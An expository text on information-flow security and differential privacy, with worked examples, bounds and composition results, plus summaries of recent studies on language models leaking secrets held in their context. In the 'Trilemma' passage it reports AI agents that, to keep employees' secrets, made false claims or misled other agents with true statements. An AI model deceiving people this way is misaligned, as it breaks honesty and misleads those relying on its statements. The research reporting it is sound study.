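The main objection to min-entropy leakage is that it is itself an average over outputs, so an output with a tiny probability hardly affects it, even if that output reveals the secret completely. Suppose a system stores whether a patient has a disease, the observer thinks both answers equally likely, and a fault prints the answer once in a million runs. The posterior vulnerability is 0.5000005, and the leakage is about 1.4 millionths of a bit. A hospital that runs the system once for each of a million patients should still expect to expose one of them.

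The leakage also depends heavily on the size of the secret. If the same fault printed a random 64-bit key, the leakage would be about 44 bits, because a one-in-a-million chance of learning the key is about 2⁴⁴ times the one-in-2⁶⁴ chance of guessing it. A leakage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the vulnerabilities used to calculate it.

The 2019 axiomatization also studies a worst-case alternative, the vulnerability after the most revealing possible output, however improbable. For the disease record this vulnerability is 1, so the leakage is a full bit. But the worst-case measure assigns the same leakage to a password checker as to a program that prints the password, because the "accept" output identifies the password. Smith dismissed an earlier worst-case measure for this reason. Differential privacy also constrains every output. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues prove that it limits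 min-entropy leakage, though a limit on leakage does not guarantee differential privacy.

Whether an average is suitable depends on how much harm a single disclosure does. It is reasonable for a password, since an attacker with one guess will almost certainly fail. It would be a poor measure of whether a system respects shutdown if a single failure could be irreversible.

A monitor that decides whether to abort a program needs a measure of leakage for the run in progress. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) shows that the traditional definition can mislead. In one example, the secret is 00, 10 or 11, with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The program outputs *a* for 00 and *b* otherwise. An observer who sees *b* has learned the first bit, yet Shannon entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1, so the traditional definition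 gives negative leakage. The chance of a correct guess also seems to fall, from 7/8 to 1/2.

Soares and colleagues separate the beliefs that guide the observer's guess from the best available knowledge about this run, which determines how likely the guess is to succeed. Once *b* appears, the observer's original guess of 00 is certainly wrong, so revising it raises the chance of success from 0 to 1/2. Calculating this still requires the whole channel, because interpreting one output requires knowing how probable it was under each of the other secrets.

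### Secrets in a language model's context

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested how well an observer can guess a secret that a language model has been told to keep. They gave eight commercial models a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number and told them never to reveal it. They then sent harmless requests and trained decoders for each model to guess the number from its replies. All eight models refused every direct request for the number, but the decoders recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1% by chance. For four-digit numbers, the best rate was 82%, on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.01% by chance.

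The min-entropy leakage is 6.6 bits for two-digit numbers, which is the whole secret, and about 13.0 of 13.3 bits for four-digit numbers. These figures are for the requests and decoders that worked best. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about the digits. The paper also reports the cross-entropy of the decoders' predictions, which for Claude Opus 4.6 was still 2.06 bits for two-digit numbers. A decoder can have this cross-entropy even if it always ranks the right number first, as long as its confidence is modest, so the remaining uncertainty does not necessarily protect the secret.

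Open-ended writing can leak other kinds of secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories while keeping a word secret, and a guesser picked which of two stories went with a given word. The guesser succeeded up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the researchers told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, the success rate for most models fell below chance. The stories still leaked information in those cases, because an observer who knows about the effect can reverse the guess.

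Fairoze and colleagues explain the digits in a similar way. They propose that a model told to protect a number tends to avoid writing it, even where it would otherwise turn up at random. They conclude that a defence would have to make the model's output probabilities almost independent of the protected value, which amounts to a capacity near zero.

For two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoders recovered whole numbers of four or more digits no more often than chance. This does not show that their leakage is small, because a better decoder might succeed. A successful decoder establishes a minimum for the leakage, but nobody can write out a language model's full channel to calculate its capacity.

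## Differential privacy as bounded interference

A program that prints a patient's diagnosis once in a million runs has almost no min-entropy leakage. Differential privacy rules out such a program because it limits every possible output separately, however improbable. Cynthia Dwork proposed differential privacy in 2006 for statistical databases, where analysts should be able to learn about a population without learning much about any one member.

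Exact statistics don't achieve this. If a firm publishes the average salary of its staff before and after one person leaves, anyone who knows the headcount can calculate that person's salary. A differentially private program therefore adds random noise to its answers. This makes it a channel, with a row for each possible database and a column for each possible answer. *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) treats privacy as a property of this channel, so nobody can judge whether a program is private from a single published answer.

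### A limit on every output

Call two databases *adjacent*, written *x* ~ *x′*, if they differ in one person's record. A channel *C* satisfies *ε-differential privacy* if

*C*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *e*^ε × *C*(*x′*, *z*) for all adjacent *x* and *x′* and every output *z*.

Adjacency is symmetric, so changing one record can raise or lower the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*^ε. For small ε this factor is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of about 10%.

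Alvim and colleagues give an example with five voters. A program publishes the number of votes for one candidate, with enough noise that *e*^ε = 2. Suppose one voter switches to this candidate and the true total rises from 2 to 3. The probabilities of the published totals change as follows:

| Published total | Probability if the true total is 2 | Probability if the true total is 3 |
|---|---|---|
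| 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

Every probability either doubles or halves, so a published 3 is evidence that the voter switched, but it changes the odds only by a factor of two. The noise also makes the answer less useful. An analyst who thinks all six totals are equally likely can guess the true one with probability 4/9, compared with 1/6 before publication, and no other program with the same ε gives a higher probability.

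If ε = 0, the factor *e*^ε is 1 and adjacent rows must be identical. Changing one record at a time can turn any database into any other, so all the rows must be identical. This is probabilistic noninterference, with the whole database as the high input. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) notes that a channel with identical rows has zero capacity and is useless, because its answers contain no information about the data. A positive ε permits some interference but limits how much any one record can cause.

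Two runs can show that a deterministic program violates noninterference, but not that a randomized program violates differential privacy, because differential privacy compares the probability of each output under one database with its probability under another. The voting program might publish 4 when the true total is 2, and 1 when it is 3. Both results are allowed, and two identical results would not show that the program is private. Evidence about the output probabilities has to come from the program's code or from many runs on each database, which is how auditors test such programs.

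For numerical answers, the standard method adds noise from the Laplace distribution. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) gives the scale of the noise as *s*/ε, where *s* is the *sensitivity*, the most that one record can change the true answer. For a count, *s* is 1. The noisy answer's density at a distance *t* from the true answer is proportional to *e*^(−ε*t*/*s*). Changing one record moves the true answer by at most *s*, so it changes the density at any point by a factor of at most *e*^ε.

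### What ε implies for the whole database

The definition limits the effect of changing one record. *On the information leakage of differentially-private mechanisms* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2015) works out how much an observer can then learn about the whole database. If each of *u* people has one of *v* possible values, one of which may be "absent", there are *v*^*u* possible databases. The min-entropy leakage of any channel is at most log₂ of the sum of its column maxima, so we need a limit on that sum.

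The distance *d* between two databases is the number of people whose values differ. Changing those values one at a time takes *d* steps, and each step changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The probability of any output therefore differs between the two databases by a factor of at most *e*^(ε*d*).

Now take any output *z*, and let *m*(*z*) be its column's maximum. Under a database at distance *d* from the one where this maximum occurs, *z* must have a probability of at least *m*(*z*)/*e*^(ε*d*). To count the databases at that distance, choose which *d* people differ and give each of them one of the *v* − 1 other values. There are

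(*u* choose *d*) × (*v* − 1)^*d*

such databases. With two people and three possible values, for example, there is one database at distance 0, four at distance 1 and four at distance 2, nine in all.

The entries in column *z* therefore add up to at least

*m*(*z*) × Σ over *d* of (*u* choose *d*) (*v* − 1)^*d* *e*^(−ε*d*) = *m*(*z*) × ((*v* − 1 + *e*^ε) / *e*^ε)^*u*,

where the equality is the binomial theorem. Each row of the channel adds up to 1, so the whole table adds up to *v*^*u*. Adding the inequality over all the columns gives

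Σ over *z* of *m*(*z*) ≤ (*v* *e*^ε / (*v* − 1 + *e*^ε))^*u*,

and taking logarithms gives the bound:

leakage ≤ *u* log₂(*v* *e*^ε / (*v* − 1 + *e*^ε)).

Alvim and colleagues use the same ingredients, but first rearrange the channel so that all its column maxima are equal. Adding up the whole table makes that step unnecessary.

The bound is 0 when ε = 0. As ε grows, it approaches *u* log₂ *v*, the size of the whole database in bits. The next table gives values for 100 people with one secret bit each. The last two columns give the highest chance of a correct guess that the bound permits, assuming all databases are equally likely at the start.

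| ε | Bits leaked per person | Bits leaked in total | Chance of guessing one person's bit | Chance of guessing all 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 7 | 0.52 | 1 in 10²⁸ |
| 1 | 0.55 | 55 | 0.73 | 1 in 40 trillion |
| 5 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | 1 in 2 |

At ε = 1 a program may leak more than half of the database's 100 bits, but an observer is very unlikely to guess the whole database. At ε = 5 the observer may guess it about half the time, and Alvim and colleagues conclude that this setting is not safe.

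The bound is tight, meaning that for every *u*, *v* and ε some ε-differentially private channel reaches it. One such channel publishes a noisy version of each person's record, giving the true value with probability *e*^ε/(*v* − 1 + *e*^ε) and each other value with probability 1/(*v* − 1 + *e*^ε). For a yes-or-no question, this is randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes give a false answer at random. At ε = 1, each answer is true 73% of the time.

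In *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2011), Barthe and Köpf were the first to connect differential privacy with the min-entropy leakage of a whole database. Their upper bound was not tight, but for *v* = 2 they found channels that leak *u* log₂(2*e*^ε/(*e*^ε + 1)) bits, the formula above, and conjectured that no channel could leak more. Alvim and colleagues independently derived the formula and proved that it is the maximum.

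Most programs publish much less than a noisy copy of every record, so they leak less. For the five voters, the bound is 5 log₂(4/3), or 2.1 bits, but the column maxima of the full voting channel add up to 8/3, so it leaks at most log₂(8/3), or 1.4 bits. A program that publishes only "yes" or "no" leaks at most one bit, however many people are in the database.

People usually care more about their own record than about the whole database. If the observer already knows everyone else's record, only *v* databases remain possible, and the formula with *u* = 1 limits the leakage about the remaining person. If a medical database lists each person as affected, unaffected or absent, and ε = 1.35, the limit is 0.98 bits. A simpler argument, using only the fact that no probability changes by more than a factor of *e*^ε, gives a limit of log₂ *e*^ε, or 1.95 bits.

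### Low leakage without differential privacy

A limit on leakage does not imply a limit on ε. For example, a program might store one secret bit, print it with probability 0.001, and print "no answer" the rest of the time.

| Secret | Prints 0 | Prints 1 | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The column maxima add up to 1.001, so the capacity is log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits. The program still violates ε-differential privacy for every finite ε, because the output 0 has probability 0.001 under one secret and zero under the other, and zero multiplied by *e*^ε is still zero. Making the disclosure rarer lowers the capacity further, but the violation remains as long as the disclosure is possible.

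Alvim and colleagues think the choice between the two measures depends on who bears the loss. A company can spread the cost of occasional breaches over many customers, but the person whose record is leaked cannot.

A common relaxation readmits rare failures. A program satisfies *(ε, δ)-differential privacy* if, for all adjacent *x* and *x′* and every set *S* of outputs,

P(output in *S*, given *x*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(output in *S*, given *x′*) + δ.

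The program in the table satisfies this with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, since changing the secret moves 0.001 of the probability from one output to another. The condition has to cover sets of outputs as well as single ones. Otherwise a program that always prints the secret with a random serial number attached could satisfy it, because each single output would have probability below δ.

Even a small δ can allow serious harm. Suppose a program picks one of 1,000 people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one record affects the output only if the program picks that person, so the program satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, even though it exposes someone every time it runs. To exclude such programs, δ has to be well below one divided by the number of people.

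Allowing a positive δ also makes it possible to use noise from a normal distribution, which can't satisfy the stricter definition because the ratio between the densities of two shifted normal distributions grows without limit far from their centres. Ünsal and Önen give a variance of 2*s*² ln(1.25/δ)/ε² for the relaxed version. Here *s* can be the straight-line distance between two lists of answers, whereas Laplace noise requires adding up the changes in all the answers.

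The difference matters when a program publishes many numbers. Suppose it publishes 100 counts and one person can change each by 1. The changes add up to 100, but the straight-line distance between the old and new counts is only 10. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, normal noise needs a standard deviation of 106, while Laplace noise needs 283. For a single count, normal noise needs 10.6 and Laplace noise needs only 2.8.

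In this case δ covers outputs far in the tails, where the ratio exceeds *e*^ε, often by only a little. In the program that prints a secret bit, δ covers complete disclosures. Both cases can have the same δ, so a user has to know how the program fails as well as how often.

### What counts as one change

The inequality applies directly only to adjacent databases, so the choice of adjacency determines what the definition protects. Ünsal and Önen describe two conventions. In one, adjacent databases have the same size and differ in one row, so the guarantee covers what a person's record contains but not whether the person took part. In the other, one database has an extra row, so the guarantee covers participation too. Replacing a record takes one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε under the second convention gives a weaker guarantee of 2ε under the first.

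A guarantee for one record may also be much weaker than a guarantee for one person. If a hospital keeps a record for each visit, changing all the data of a patient with 20 visits means changing 20 records. At ε = 0.1, this can change the probability of an output by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, compared with about 1.1 for a single visit. Each new answer computed from the data weakens the guarantee further, because its ε is added to the total.

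Alvim and colleagues prove their general result for any inputs whose adjacency relation is symmetrical enough, so the definition is not limited to databases. To apply it to an AI adviser, one might call two situations adjacent if they have the same facts and differ only in the result the adviser is pursuing.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala raise the main objection to adjacency based on one record. They argue, as Alvim and colleagues report, that when records are correlated, the definition can fail to provide the privacy people generally expect from it.

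Suppose a hospital publishes the number of people with an infection, using Laplace noise with ε = 1. Ten relatives live together, and either all of them caught the infection or none did, with equal probability. An observer who knows the infection status of everyone outside the family can narrow the true count to two numbers, 10 apart. By choosing the one closer to the published number, the observer identifies the family's status correctly 99.7% of the time. If only one person's status were unknown, the two possible counts would be 1 apart and the same method would be right 70% of the time.

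The observer gains nearly a full bit about each relative, although the bound for one person at ε = 1 is 0.55 bits. This does not violate the bound, which applies only to an observer who already knows everyone else's record. In this family, such an observer could infer the tenth record from the other nine before the hospital published anything. The bound for the whole database does not require this knowledge and holds for every prior, including priors with correlations.

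Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, reply that the objection mistakes a limit on causation for a limit on association. On the causal reading, one replaces a single record in the existing database and runs the program again. In the example this changes the count by 1, however strongly the relatives' records are correlated. On the associative reading, the question is how the output's probability depends on whether a given relative is infected. The other nine records then change too, so the count changes by 10. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* attributes the difference to whether the sensitive fact changes before the data exist, as on the associative reading, or afterwards, as on the causal one.

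The causal guarantee needs no assumption about how the records are related. It also matches how noninterference treats McLean's audit file, where a secret entry predicts a public one but does not influence it.

Limiting everything an observer can infer would come close to a goal Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977, that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this standard. If an observer knows that someone earns exactly the average salary of a firm's staff, publishing the average reveals that person's salary, even if the person has never worked there. Tschantz, Datta and Sen point out in *SaTC*, a research poster, that the associative reading would also forbid a study from reporting that smoking causes cancer, because the finding tells people something about every smoker.

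Attempts to build correlations into the definition can instead make it too permissive. One approach calls a program private if someone without a person's record could simulate its output. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* shows that when records depend strongly on one another, the simulator can reconstruct the missing record from the others, so even a program that publishes the entire database counts as private.

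The causal reading clarifies what differential privacy guarantees, but that may be less than the family in the example wants. As Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues point out, an adversary can still use correlations to uncover sensitive information about a person. The hospital could define adjacency so that a whole household counts as one record, but it would then need ten times as much noise to protect a family of ten, and it would have to know in advance whose records are related. The causal reading fits shutdown and manipulation better, because the concern there is what an AI system's aims cause other people to do, not what someone could infer about those aims.

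## Secrecy defined by what an observer can know

Keeping a secret requires limiting what others can infer. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill define secrecy as the requirement that an observer never come to know certain facts about another party. They build on the *runs-and-systems* model, which gives "know" a precise meaning.

### Knowledge as what looks the same

The model treats a system as a set of runs, or executions. At each moment of a run every agent, whether a person or a program, has a *local state*. This contains all the information the agent has access to, such as the messages it has received and perhaps the time on a clock. A *point* (*r*, *m*) is a run *r* together with a time *m*, and *r_i*(*m*) is agent *i*'s local state there. The points that look the same to agent *i* are

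*K_i*(*r*, *m*) = {(*r′*, *m′*) : *r′_i*(*m′*) = *r_i*(*m*)}.

Agent *i* knows a fact at (*r*, *m*) if the fact is true at every point in this set. Suppose Low has tried A on the login screen with three possible passwords and seen "reject". The password is B at some of the points that look the same to Low and C at others, but never A. Low therefore knows that the password isn't A, but doesn't know whether it is B.

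This notion of knowledge assumes unlimited reasoning power. An observer who intercepts an encrypted message counts as knowing its content if only one message is consistent with the ciphertext, even if finding it would take centuries. When computational limits matter, Halpern and O'Neill suggest replacing knowledge with what an agent can compute.

High maintains *total secrecy* with respect to Low if every local state Low can be in is compatible with every local state High can be in:

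*K_L*(*r*, *m*) ∩ *K_H*(*r′*, *m′*) ≠ ∅ for all points (*r*, *m*) and (*r′*, *m′*).

Equivalently, Low never knows any fact about High's local state, except facts that hold at every point. This requirement is too strong for almost any real system. If both parties can see a clock, Low knows at noon that High is not in a state that occurs only at midnight. Total secrecy also prevents High from watching Low, since whatever High saw would link their states.

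Halpern and O'Neill relax the definition in two ways. An *information function* picks out the part of High's state that needs protection, such as its inputs. An *allowability function* *C* gives, for each point, the set of points that Low is not allowed to rule out. *C-secrecy* then requires

*K_L*(*r*, *m*) ∩ *K_H*(*r′*, *m′*) ≠ ∅ for all (*r*, *m*) and all (*r′*, *m′*) in *C*(*r*, *m*).

If *C*(*r*, *m*) contains every point at time *m*, the result is *synchronous secrecy*, which lets Low know nothing about High except the time. For the login screen, *C*(*r*, *m*) could contain only the points at time *m* where Low's guess would get the same result. Low may then rule out A after the rejection, but must still consider both B and C possible.

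Synchronous secrecy concerns only High's current state, so if High forgets old data, Low could later learn it without violating the definition. Halpern and O'Neill therefore recommend proving secrecy assuming that agents remember everything. Under that assumption, synchronous secrecy also means that Low can never rule out that High is in a given state at some time during the run.

### Older definitions in the same terms

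Some definitions that compare executions are special cases of secrecy defined by knowledge. *Separability* requires that for any two executions there is a third that combines everything Low sees and does in the first with everything High sees and does in the second. Halpern and O'Neill show that separability implies synchronous secrecy in systems where all parties act in step. Generalized noninterference, which combines Low's view with only High's inputs, likewise implies synchronous secrecy for those inputs.

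The converses also require that an infinite execution be possible whenever all its finite beginnings are. Suppose High enters either 0 forever or 1 forever. Low sees some number of 0s followed by 1s forever, except in a single run where High enters 0s and Low sees only 0s. Separability fails because an endless row of 0s reveals High's input. Synchronous secrecy holds because Low cannot tell at any finite time that the 0s will never stop. Treating this system as secure seems more sensible, since no observer ever sees the whole of an infinite run.

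Separability and generalized noninterference are both special cases of *nondeducibility*, which Sutherland proposed in 1986. Nondeducibility requires every possible view of one party to be compatible with every possible view of the other. McLean objected that because this condition is symmetric, it detects shared information but not the direction of flow. In his example, a low user enters a number, the system shows it to a high user, and the high user must enter a different one. The low user can then rule out one high input, so the system violates nondeducibility even though information flowed only from low to high.

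Halpern and O'Neill reply that the symmetry disappears once the definition protects only part of High's state. Protecting only part of the state doesn't help in McLean's example if that part is High's input, because the input depends on what the low user typed.

### Adding probability

Compatibility can also be far too weak. Suppose High types one of 10,000 equally likely words and the system shows it to Low. In 1% of runs, a cosmic ray disrupts the transmission and Low gets a random word instead. Any word Low sees is compatible with any word High might have typed, so synchronous secrecy holds. But there is a just over 99% chance that the word Low sees is the one High typed.

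*Probabilistic synchronous secrecy* rules this out. At each time, each of High's possible states must have the same conditional probability whatever Low has seen. Calculating these probabilities requires probabilities for High's choices, which are often unknown. Halpern and O'Neill show that one can instead require each of Low's possible observations to have the same probability under all of High's initial choices. Low then gains no evidence about the choice, and all the rows of the channel matrix are identical.

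### Sending a message through a secure system

Wittbold and Johnson showed in 1990 that a system can hide every high input and still let High send Low any message. In a simplified version of their example, the system picks a random bit *x* at each step and shows it to High. High enters a bit *y*, and Low sees *x* xor *y*. To send a bit *z*, High enters *z* xor *x*:

| Bit High wants to send, *z* | Random bit High sees, *x* | Bit High enters, *y* | Bit Low sees, *x* xor *y* |
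|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Low always sees *z*, but whether Low sees 0 or 1, High may have entered either bit, so the system satisfies generalized noninterference. Considering probabilities doesn't reveal the problem either, because if *x* is a fair coin toss, *y* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Low sees.

O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong explain in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* why protecting inputs fails here. The secret *z* exists only in the rule High uses to choose inputs, so it never enters the program as an input or as the initial value of a variable. They call this rule a *strategy*, a function from everything High has seen and entered so far to High's next input.

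A suitable definition therefore has to compare High's strategies while holding Low's fixed. Anything Low might see when High follows one strategy must also be possible when High follows any other. The xor program violates this definition because Low can never see a 1 while High follows the strategy for sending 0s. Halpern and O'Neill point out that this is synchronous secrecy again, with High's strategy as the protected part of its state. They blame the earlier failure on models that describe High only by its inputs and outputs.

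Comparing strategies also gives the right answer for McLean's two users. Whatever number the low user enters, the high user could be following any rule that picks a different number, so the low user learns nothing about which rule the high user follows.

Clark and Hunt's *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* shows that for deterministic programs, it is unnecessary to consider strategies as well as inputs. With no random choices to react to, a given pair of strategies always leads to the same sequence of inputs. So if changing the high inputs never affects what Low sees, changing High's strategy can't either. The xor attack depends on a random bit that High sees before acting and Low doesn't see.

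### Gradual release

Many programs have to disclose a secret at some point. A film distributor, for example, might send out an encrypted film early and publish the key on the day of release. *Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) lets the programmer mark such disclosures with "declassify" and requires that the observer learn nothing at any other moment.

They represent the observer's knowledge as the set of secret inputs that could have produced what the observer has seen. If a program publishes the sum of two secret numbers and the sum is 10, the set contains all pairs that add up to 10. Let *k_i* be this set after the *i*-th observation. Further observations can only shrink it. A program satisfies *gradual release* if

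*k_i* = *k_(i−1)* whenever the *i*-th observation is not a marked release.

For a program without any marked releases, this is the same as noninterference. In the following examples, *l* and *l1* are public and *h* and *h1* are secret:

| Program | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| l := h | Rejected | The assignment reveals *h* without a release |
| l := declassify(h); l := h | Accepted | The second assignment adds nothing new |
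| if h then l := declassify(h1) | Rejected | When *h* is 0, the program ends without a release, which reveals *h* |
| l := declassify(h != 0); if l then l1 := declassify(h1) | Accepted | A release has already revealed whether *h* is 0 |

*Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security*, a 2012 paper, expresses a similar condition in a logic of knowledge and time.

Gradual release limits when the observer may learn something, but not what a release may reveal. *VERONICA* (2020), which uses a definition of this kind for concurrent programs, gives an example where a person's day and month of birth are public but the year is secret. The program publishes the day only if the person was born after 2000. A policy that only checks which value is released would accept this program, even though publishing the day also reveals that the person was born after 2000. *Assuming You Knew* (2026) requires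 that the observer's knowledge grow only as a release policy allows, and the programmer writes that policy into the program as assumptions.

### When a refusal gives the secret away

The program that releases *h1* only when *h* is nonzero reveals *h* by staying silent. Silence can also reveal a secret in conversation. Suppose a reporter asks a company's AI agent whether the company is about to be sold, and the reporter knows how the agent handles such questions.

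| Policy | If there is no sale | If there is a sale | What the reporter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline only if there is a sale | "No" | Declines | Whether there is a sale |
| Always deny it | "No" | "No" | Nothing, but the agent lies if there is a sale |
| Always decline | Declines | Declines | Nothing |

An agent can keep this secret honestly only if it also declines to answer when it has nothing to hide. Declining in some of those cases gives partial protection. Suppose the reporter initially thinks a sale has a 10% chance, and the agent always declines when there is a sale and half the time when there isn't. A refusal then raises the reporter's estimate to 18%, rather than the 100% it would reach if the agent declined only when there was a sale.

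*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests how AI agents handle such a conflict. In a simulated company, personal agents assign two jobs on behalf of employees. Each job needs a data scientist, one to work with Bob and the other to work with Dan, a product manager. The two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each told friends in private messages that they refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them. Their agents can read these messages. The standard instructions forbid the agents to reveal or hint at anything private, but Dan's agent presses anyone who turns down a job to say what the actual obstacle is.

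The researchers ran seven open-weight models ten times each, which gave 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Among them, 41 made false claims, 66 misled the others using only true statements, and 28 did neither. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both jobs properly staffed. The researchers also varied the confidentiality instruction:

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false claims | Misled with true statements |
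|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| Standard | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% |

The strict instruction nearly eliminated open disclosure, but agents deceived more often under it than with no instruction. When the researchers added an order never to lie for five of the models, the number of agents that made false claims under the strict instruction barely changed, from 30 to 28 out of 100. False claims by the same five models fell more, from 30% to 13% of agents, when Dan's agent stopped pressing for reasons under the standard instruction, though misleading use of true statements rose from 41% to 52%.

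The 1% figure includes only direct statements. It leaves out messages such as "for personal reasons", even when an agent sends one right after turning down the job with Bob. To see what others inferred, Taraz and colleagues searched the agents' written reasoning in 82 runs with the strict instruction. In 62 of them, one data scientist's agent considered whether the other data scientist was also avoiding Bob, usually by extrapolating from its own employee's secret. Dan's agent considered this in 19 runs.

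Bob's agent was slower to suspect anything. In 38 of its 70 runs under the standard instruction, the researchers found no clear direct disclosure about Bob. In eight of those 38, his agent explicitly considered that a data scientist might not want to work with him, and it eventually dismissed the idea in six of the eight. After a direct disclosure, it considered this in 29 of 32 runs. Prior knowledge may explain the difference between the two agents, since Carol's agent already knows that one person has a reason to avoid Bob, while Bob's agent starts with no such hint.

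An observer who knew how the agents behave without the secret could infer much more. A related experiment under the strict instruction compared runs in which Alice wanted to avoid Bob with runs in which she didn't. Without that wish, she ended up working with Bob in all 62 runs, across seven models. With it, the agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 never accepted the job in ten runs each. A lasting refusal from either model was therefore strong evidence of the secret in this experiment, whatever reason the agent gave. It would be weaker evidence in a real office, because people turn down work for many reasons.

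Honest statements can also narrow the possibilities. Claude Opus 5 sometimes said that the obstacle was neither the time of the meeting nor the work itself, which left only the partner. Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning of agents that had disclosed something and found that, in their last check before posting, the agents often looked for names and not for what a reader could infer.

Even if Alice's agent gave no reasons, its choice of job would reveal something about the secret, because others can see it. Under noninterference, the agent would have to choose as if she had no objection to Bob, and so accept the job with him. Any rule that lets the agent act on her wish has to permit some disclosure. Alice could decide in advance how much, for instance by letting the agent say only that she can't take this job.

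## Why secure components can form an insecure system

Engineers build large systems from parts and would like to check each part once, then trust it wherever they use it. Generalized noninterference doesn't allow this, because two components that each satisfy it can form a system that leaks. Daryl McCullough, who introduced the definition, gave the standard example. McLean (1994) repeats it in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* and calculates the size of the leak.

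### Two components with nothing to cancel

Each component receives high messages and eventually sends one high reply to each. It also handles a low "cancel" command. If it has replied to every high message by then, it may tell the low user "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. If any high message is still unanswered, it must stay silent.

On its own, such a component satisfies generalized noninterference. No matter how many high messages arrive, the component may have replied to all of them in time, so both the answer and silence remain possible. Observing either one therefore does not rule out any sequence of high inputs.

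Two of these components can be connected in a loop. High messages from outside go to the front component, its replies go to the back component as new messages, and the back component's replies return to the front. The front component also passes on the cancel command, so both handle it at the same moment.

Once a high message has entered, it circulates forever, because each reply is a new message that needs a reply. One of the components therefore always has a message waiting and must stay silent. If the low user gets "nothing to cancel" from both, no high message can have entered, so the combined system violates generalized noninterference. The argument assumes that messages travel instantly. Otherwise both components could answer while a message was travelling between them.

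To measure the leak, McLean imagines a *Trojan horse*, a malicious program that has access to high data and tries to signal to the low user. The Trojan horse can block all high input or flood the system with it. A component with nothing waiting answers half the time. Under flooding, one component is busy when the command arrives, and the two are equally likely to be the busy one.

| What the low user receives | High input blocked | High input flooded |
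|---|---|---|
| No answer | 25% | 50% |
| An answer from the front component only | 25% | 25% |
| An answer from the back component only | 25% | 25% |
| Answers from both | 25% | 0% |

Each component has zero capacity on its own if it is fast enough to reply to every high message before the next one arrives, because it then answers half the time whatever the Trojan horse does. A slower component would already leak a little, and the loop would make the leak worse.

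To find the combined system's capacity for min-entropy leakage, we add the larger probability in each row of the table, which gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/4. The capacity is log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits. A low user who thinks blocking and flooding equally likely can correctly guess which one occurred 62.5% of the time.

McLean uses Shannon capacity, the average number of bits per use that a sender can transmit reliably over many uses. The two middle rows are the same in both columns, so they carry no information, and they account for half of all results. In the other half, flooding always produces silence, while blocking produces silence or two answers with equal probability. If the Trojan horse blocks with probability *b*, it transmits

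*H*(*b*/2) − *b*

bits in this half, where *H*(*p*) is the Shannon entropy of an event with probability *p*. The maximum is log₂(5/4), at *b* = 2/5. The capacity is therefore ½ log₂(5/4), or about 0.16 bits per symbol. McLean gives about 0.17.

A low user who watches only one component still learns something, because that component answers 50% of the time under blocking and 25% under flooding. The Shannon capacity is then about 0.05 bits, but the min-entropy capacity is still 0.32 bits, because a single guess is just as likely to be right as when the user watches both components. The second component's answer helps more when the Trojan horse repeats its signal. If it blocks high input for ten cancel commands in a row, the low user has a 94% chance of seeing a double answer at least once, which shows for certain that the input was blocked.

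### How feedback removes the missing run

McLean compares three ways to combine two systems. In a *product*, the systems run side by side, unconnected. In a *cascade*, the output of one is the input of the other. In *feedback*, each system's output is input to the other. The table shows which security definitions the combined system always satisfies when both components satisfy them.

| Definition | Which run must exist | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
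|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | For any two runs, a third with the low events of one and the high events of the other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | For any run, the same run with all high inputs and outputs deleted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninference | For any run, one with the same low events and no high inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generalized noninterference | For any two runs, a third with the low events of one and the high inputs of the other | Yes | Yes | No |

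The two generalized definitions don't fix the high outputs, so we can choose outputs that make the required run possible. Suppose a run of the front component includes the answer "nothing to cancel", and we need a run with the same answer and one more high message. We can add a high output that replies to the extra message, so the component again has nothing waiting.

In a cascade, the added reply becomes a new message for the back component. We add a reply there too, and it leaves the system. In a loop, that second reply returns to the front component as another unanswered message. Each repair makes another necessary, and the run that the definition requires doesn't exist.

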